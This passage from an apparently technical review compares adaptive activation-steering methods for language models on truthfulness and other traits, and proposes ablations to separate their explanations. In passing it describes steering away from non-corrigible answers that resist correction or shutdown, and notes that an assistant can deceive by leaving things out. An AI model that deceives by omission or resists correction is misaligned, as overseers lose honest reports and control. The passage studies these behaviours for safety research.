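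3. Pair each untruthful cluster with one truthful cluster. Each pair gives a direction, from the centre of the first to the centre of the second. Of all possible pairings, keep the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity with each other.
4. During generation, choose one of these directions using the current activation. One version takes the direction that belongs to the nearest cluster. The other takes the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, so as to disturb its existing meaning as little as possible.

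Suppose the untruthful clusters are centred at (0, 0) and (6, 0) and the truthful ones at (1, 3) and (5, 3), with equally many examples in each. Pairing neighbours gives the directions (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The other pairing gives (5, 3) and (−5, 3), with a cosine similarity of about −0.47, so the method keeps the first pairing. The ordinary difference of means is (0, 3), the average of the two directions kept. Adding it moves the centre of each untruthful cluster to within one unit of a truthful cluster's centre. In this example the chosen directions are more accurate, but a fixed direction would also work.

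The table shows combined truthfulness and informativeness scores on TruthfulQA, out of 100, for the perpendicular version of IDEEA and two kinds of fixed vector.

| Model | No steering | Fixed vectors in attention heads | Fixed vector at one layer | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 79.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
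| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 81.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 | 57.2 |

IDEEA beat the better fixed vector in four of the six models, and its average gain across all six was about 4 points. The scores varied by roughly 2 to 7 points between subsets of the questions, so only the gains on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B are clear.

The comparison is fairly careful. Wang and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the strength for the head-level vectors, and the layer and strength for the single-layer vector. They always chose settings on four fifths of the test questions and tested them on the remaining fifth. They tried five times as many settings for IDEEA as for the head-level vectors, because they also tuned its number of clusters.

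On average, IDEEA improved the combined score by making answers more informative, not more truthful. Across the six models, 90.4% of answers were truthful with either IDEEA or the fixed vectors in attention heads, but the share of informative answers rose from 76% with the fixed vectors to 85% with IDEEA. In Llama-2-7B, the share of uninformative answers fell from 45% to 15%. Choosing the direction therefore made the models less evasive on average, which is useful because an assistant can deceive by leaving things out. But this isn't evidence that different questions need different directions to be answered truthfully.

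Giving the method more freedom made its results worse. In one variant, each activation could combine its nearest truthful cluster with its nearest untruthful one, whether or not they were a pair. This variant scored lower than the nearest-cluster version in all six models, by 3.3 points on average. Letting the number of clusters differ from head to head lowered the score by another 4.1 points. So the method seems to benefit from the rule that makes its directions agree, which also makes them easier to replace with a single vector.

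### Steering along a curve

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel PCA to let the steering direction change continuously with the activation. Ordinary PCA describes activations by their positions along a few main axes. Kernel PCA with a polynomial kernel does the same after adding powers and products of the original numbers, so a straight line in the new coordinates can be a curve in activation space.

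1. Fit kernel PCA to activations from contrasting answers, and keep 20 coordinates.
2. Compute the difference of means in those coordinates.
3. For each new token, convert the activation to the 20 coordinates and add a multiple of the difference.
4. Convert the result back to an activation, and restore the part of the original that the 20 coordinates didn't capture.

The same steering step in a curved coordinate can move two activations in opposite directions, which adding a fixed vector can't do. Suppose the coordinate is x² and steering adds 5 to it. An activation at x = 2 moves to x = 3, because 4 + 5 = 9, and an activation at x = −2 moves to x = −3.

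The experiments covered eight traits, none of them honesty, on Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The straight baseline was a difference of means at the same layer. For the first four traits, the table shows the largest rise in the probability of choosing the matching answer, in percentage points. For the last four, it shows the rise in a judge's score out of 100 for open-ended answers.

| Trait | Phi, curved | Phi, straight | Llama, curved | Llama, straight |
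|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 93.4 | 2.1 | 17 | 21 |
| Power-seeking | 14.9 | 2.9 | 47 | 16 |
| Self-awareness | 25.4 | 0.6 | 24 | 14 |
| Wealth-seeking | 6.7 | 2.3 | 28 | 15 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 37.9 | 41.4 |
| Humour | 75 | 85 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| Rudeness | 100 | 61 | 26.1 | 85.7 |
| Sadness | 100 | 85 | 19.5 | 15.4 |

Curved steering did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but in only three of the eight open-ended ones. Straight steering barely affected Phi on any multiple-choice trait, although it strongly affected Phi's style. The vector or its range of strengths may have been poorly suited to the multiple-choice questions.

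To test whether different regions need different directions, Raval and colleagues clustered Llama's activations for non-corrigible answers, which are those that resist correction or shutdown. For each cluster, they computed a separate vector towards the matching corrigible answers. These vectors pointed well away from the overall difference of means and formed distinct groups. Small steps along the curve, converted back to activation space, also fell into several groups when compared with the overall direction. The pattern was generally clearer for the four multiple-choice traits than for the four styles.

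But the straight vector did better in only one multiple-choice case, corrigibility in Llama, so large differences between local directions evidently don't guarantee that following them helps.

The answer format could also have produced the groups. The researchers shuffled which option, A or B, showed the trait. If the activations cluster by letter, one cluster contains non-corrigible answers labelled A, whose corrigible partners are labelled B, and another contains non-corrigible answers labelled B, whose partners are labelled A. The first cluster's local vector would then be the trait plus a shift from A to B, and the second's would be the trait plus a shift from B to A. Averaging over both clusters would cancel the shifts and leave the trait. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the styles, which have no answer letters, show the pattern less clearly. Counting the letters in each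 cluster would test it.

Curved steering also changes the length of the push. For power-seeking, self-awareness and wealth-seeking, activations farther from their matching answer tended to receive longer pushes (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54). For corrigibility, they tended to receive shorter ones (−0.42). The straight vector had the same length everywhere, so some of curved steering's gain over it may come from varying the strength.

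Another measurement, which the researchers present as evidence against a linear geometry, is hard to interpret. They trained networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and then reconstruct the activations from them. They then divided the distance along the reconstructed surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates, and they treat ratios far from 1 as a sign of curvature. But a network that reconstructed activations by multiplying every coordinate by five would give a ratio of 5 even if the surface were flat.

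### Computing a correction for each question

A separate group, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *TruthFlow*, trained a network to produce a new vector for each question.

1. For each training question, record the activation at the question's last token.
2. Average the activations over a correct answer and over an incorrect one, and subtract the second average from the first. This is the question's correction vector.
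3. Train the network on points along the line from the question's activation to its correction vector, so that it learns which way to move at each point.
4. For a new question, start from its activation and follow the network's output for 16 small steps. The end point is the predicted correction vector.
5. Keep only the part of this vector that lies along the 10 to 20 main axes of the training corrections, then add it, times α, to every token at one layer.

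For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the network has about 110 million parameters, and it was trained on 408 questions. The table shows the share of answers GPT-4 judged truthful times the share it judged informative on the other 409 questions. The fixed baseline, Inference-Time Intervention, adds fixed vectors in attention heads.

| Model | No steering | Fixed vectors in attention heads | TruthFlow |
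|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.6 | 43.1 | 54.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.8 | 47.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.3 | 61.5 | 73.4 |

TruthFlow beat the fixed vectors by 6 to 12 points. Its advantage includes more truthful answers, unlike IDEEA's. In Llama-3-8B, 65% of answers were truthful with TruthFlow and 55% with the fixed vectors.

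However, the baseline is weak. It scored lower than no steering in four of the six models. Wang and colleagues list the layer, strength and training length they chose for TruthFlow in each model, but they don't describe a search for the best settings for the fixed vectors. The two methods also act on different parts of the network, which can matter a great deal. In the IDEEA experiments on Llama-2-7B, the fixed vector at one layer scored 25 points higher than the fixed vectors in attention heads. The comparison lacks a baseline that adds the average of the 408 correction vectors at TruthFlow's own layer, with a tuned strength. This would take almost no extra compute, since the training procedure already computes those vectors.

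Step 5, which discards the part of each vector outside the main axes, improved the scores, which suggests that much of the useful steering effect is common to many questions. In Gemma-2-9B, it raised the score from 64.7 to 73.4 at the same strength. In Llama-3-8B, the full question-specific vectors scored 48.2, almost the same as no steering, and the trimmed ones scored 61.2. However, the researchers also raised α from 1.0 to 4.3 in Llama-3-8B to make up for the shorter vectors, which may have affected the score.

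Keeping too few axes also lost much of the gain, but each axis removed shortens the push. Unless the strength rises to compensate, we can't tell whether the loss comes from the missing directions or the weaker push, so this result doesn't show that one direction isn't enough.

The gain largely disappeared on other datasets. After training on all of TruthfulQA, TruthFlow changed Llama-3-8B's combined score from 33.86 to 33.87 on HaluEval, from 50.4 to 51.2 on Natural Questions and from 55.4 to 56.5 on TriviaQA. The fixed vectors lowered the scores by 9 to 18 points. But the researchers had reduced TruthFlow's strength to between 0.5 and 1.5 for these tests, so weaker steering may be the main reason its scores didn't fall.

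### Recomputing the direction at every step

Two more methods generate directions from the input. K-Steering follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier and recomputes it as the activation changes. HyperSteer uses a trained network to turn a written description of the desired behaviour and the model's activations into a steering vector.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, combine a written description with repeated steps in a method called FLAS. A trained network outputs a velocity v, which depends on the activation h, the time t and the description c. FLAS then applies

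h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) v(h_k, kT/N, c)

for N steps, usually three. The total time T serves as the steering strength. At each step, the network reads the description, combines information from the current and earlier tokens, and computes a push for each token separately. If v depended only on the description, the whole procedure would reduce to adding a fixed vector T times.

The network has 98 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B. Jin and colleagues trained it to make the frozen model write example answers for about 16,000 concepts, then tested it on AxBench, whose concepts don't test honesty. A judge gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

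| Method, on Gemma-2-2B | Concepts seen in training | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 |
| FLAS, one step | – | 0.837 |
| FLAS, three steps | 1.025 | 1.015 |

The strength of the difference of means was tuned for each concept, and both methods acted at layer 20. Their training data differed, though, since FLAS learned from thousands of concepts together. The amount of data clearly matters. When Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on 1,900 concepts, it still scored below prompting on new ones, and it overtook prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. The ability to bend and recompute its path was therefore not enough for FLAS to outperform prompting.

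Jin and colleagues conclude from the paths that effective steering must be curved and vary by token. With ten steps and a large enough T, the early steps had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with the late ones. With three steps, the total pushes at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

These figures describe what the network learned, and a straighter path might have worked too. An average cosine of 0.29 also means that the pushes have a substantial component in common. If all the pushes were equally long, their average direction would have a cosine of about √0.29, or 0.54, with a typical push. Because many different vectors can have the same effect on a behaviour, pushes can differ widely even when steering doesn't require it.

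### Changing attention instead of adding a vector

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, don't add a vector at all. In each layer, attention uses four matrices to decide which earlier tokens matter and what information to bring from them. MetaSteer adds a small trained change to each matrix:

W' = W + λABᵀ

A and B are narrow matrices, so the change has far fewer parameters than W. The researchers train them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers for many concepts, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The changes stay fixed after training, but their effect on the activations still depends on the context, because attention compares the current token with every earlier one.

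On AxBench, MetaSteer scored 1.51 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.05 for prompting, and 1.55 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.32 for prompting. Prompting scored 0.76 on new concepts in Jin and colleagues' tests of the same Gemma model, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable. In a test of personality traits, MetaSteer and the best reference method both scored above 4.9 and differed by at most 0.05.

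Jafari and colleagues measure how closely MetaSteer's average effect on the activations aligns with a difference-of-means vector for the same concept. They point out that low alignment would not rule out some other fixed direction. MetaSteer is also more like ordinary fine-tuning with small adapters than like steering, so its success is weak evidence about whether the original model has a usable direction.

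### Does a higher score rule out a fixed direction?

Even if an adaptive method beats a fixed vector because the best direction changes with the context, a fixed direction could still be enough. A direction can work in every context without being the best one in any of them.

An adaptive method can do better than a fixed direction in two contexts even when the fixed direction works in both. Suppose the gradients of the log-odds of an honest answer in the two contexts are perpendicular and both of length 1, and that pushes longer than 1 damage the text. Following each context's own gradient adds 1 to the log-odds in both contexts, while pushing along the fixed direction halfway between the gradients adds 0.71. If the model starts at even odds, the adaptive method raises the probability of an honest answer to 73%, and the fixed direction raises it to 67%.

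An adaptive method can score higher than a fixed vector even if the best direction doesn't change with context. The fixed vector may be a poor one, as seems likely for TruthFlow's baseline. The adaptive method may also gain from varying the steering strength, which Herbster and colleagues did while keeping one direction.

A trained network might also supply the behaviour itself. FLAS starts from a copy of one of Gemma's layers and learns to make the model produce particular kinds of text. It could work out some of the answer's content and write it into the activation. Its success would then show what 98 million extra parameters can do, but little about how the model itself represents the concept. IDEEA is less open to this objection because it only finds cluster centres and trains no network. However, it also has the weakest claim to making models more truthful than a fixed vector does.

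### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Comparing five versions of the same method, with the same training data and at the same layer, would show where a gain comes from.

| Version | Direction | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | One for all inputs | One for all inputs |
| Borrowed strength | One for all inputs | Copied from the adaptive method |
| Equal length | Adapted to the input | One for all inputs |
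| Shuffled | Computed for a different input | Copied from the adaptive method |
| Full method | Adapted to the input | Adapted to the input |

If borrowed strength does as well as the full method, the gain comes from strength. If the shuffled version does as well, matching the direction to the input contributes nothing, and the method may have just found a better set of vectors. If matching does help, the full method should clearly outperform both.

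For FLAS or TruthFlow, it would also help to train a network of the same size that outputs only a number, which scales one learned vector. This retains the extra parameters but keeps the direction fixed. The control is imperfect because one number per token can carry much less information than a whole vector.

To rule out a fixed direction, researchers would also have to search for the single vector with the best effect in its worst context, trying a range of strengths in each context, and find that it still failed somewhere. Beating a difference of means is not enough, because that is only one of the possible fixed directions.

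The published ablations cover parts of this design. IDEEA's ablations vary the pairing and the number of clusters but never assign directions at random. TruthFlow compares results on Gemma with and without the shared axes, holding α constant, and the results suggest that the question-specific remainder does more harm than good. FLAS does worse with one step than with three, which shows that extra steps help, but the one-step version still computes a different push for each token.

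In a side experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, recomputed vectors steered less well than the original. This experiment comes closest to the equal-length comparison, but it tested personality traits and only one way of recomputing a difference of means, so it can't show which approach works better for honesty.

### What stronger steering costs

An adaptive method could still be worth using if it controlled behaviour with less damage to the model. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including the difference of means, HyperSteer, FLAS, fine-tuning and prompting. They varied the strength of each adjustable method and measured how clearly the answers expressed each of up to 500 concepts. They also measured fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and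 performance on TruthfulQA.

In both models, no activation steering method, fixed or adaptive, expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. This result qualifies FLAS's win over prompting on AxBench, which counts only instruction-following and fluency as side effects. Effects and side effects generally both increased with steering strength.

Methods that learned their intervention by optimization usually had a better balance between intended effects and side effects than those that extracted it directly from activations. This doesn't show an advantage for adaptive directions, because the learned group includes plain fixed vectors as well as FLAS. One method with strong effects keeps a learned direction fixed and varies only how strongly it is applied to each token. Used at all layers of Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept score by 1.30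 points on a scale of 0 to 2, but lowered the normalized side-effect measures by an average of 0.12.

Prompting may have been easier in these tests than it would be in honesty steering. The prompts in these tests don't tell the model to suppress the concept, but in the code-review case the system prompt tells the assistant to deflect, so an added request for honesty would contradict an existing instruction.

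Yang and colleagues also chose one steering strength for each method using English prompts, then used it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Steering often still had the intended effect, but it tended to reduce the answers' fluency and relevance to the instruction more than in English. Checking only whether the steered behaviour still appears in a new context would miss that damage.
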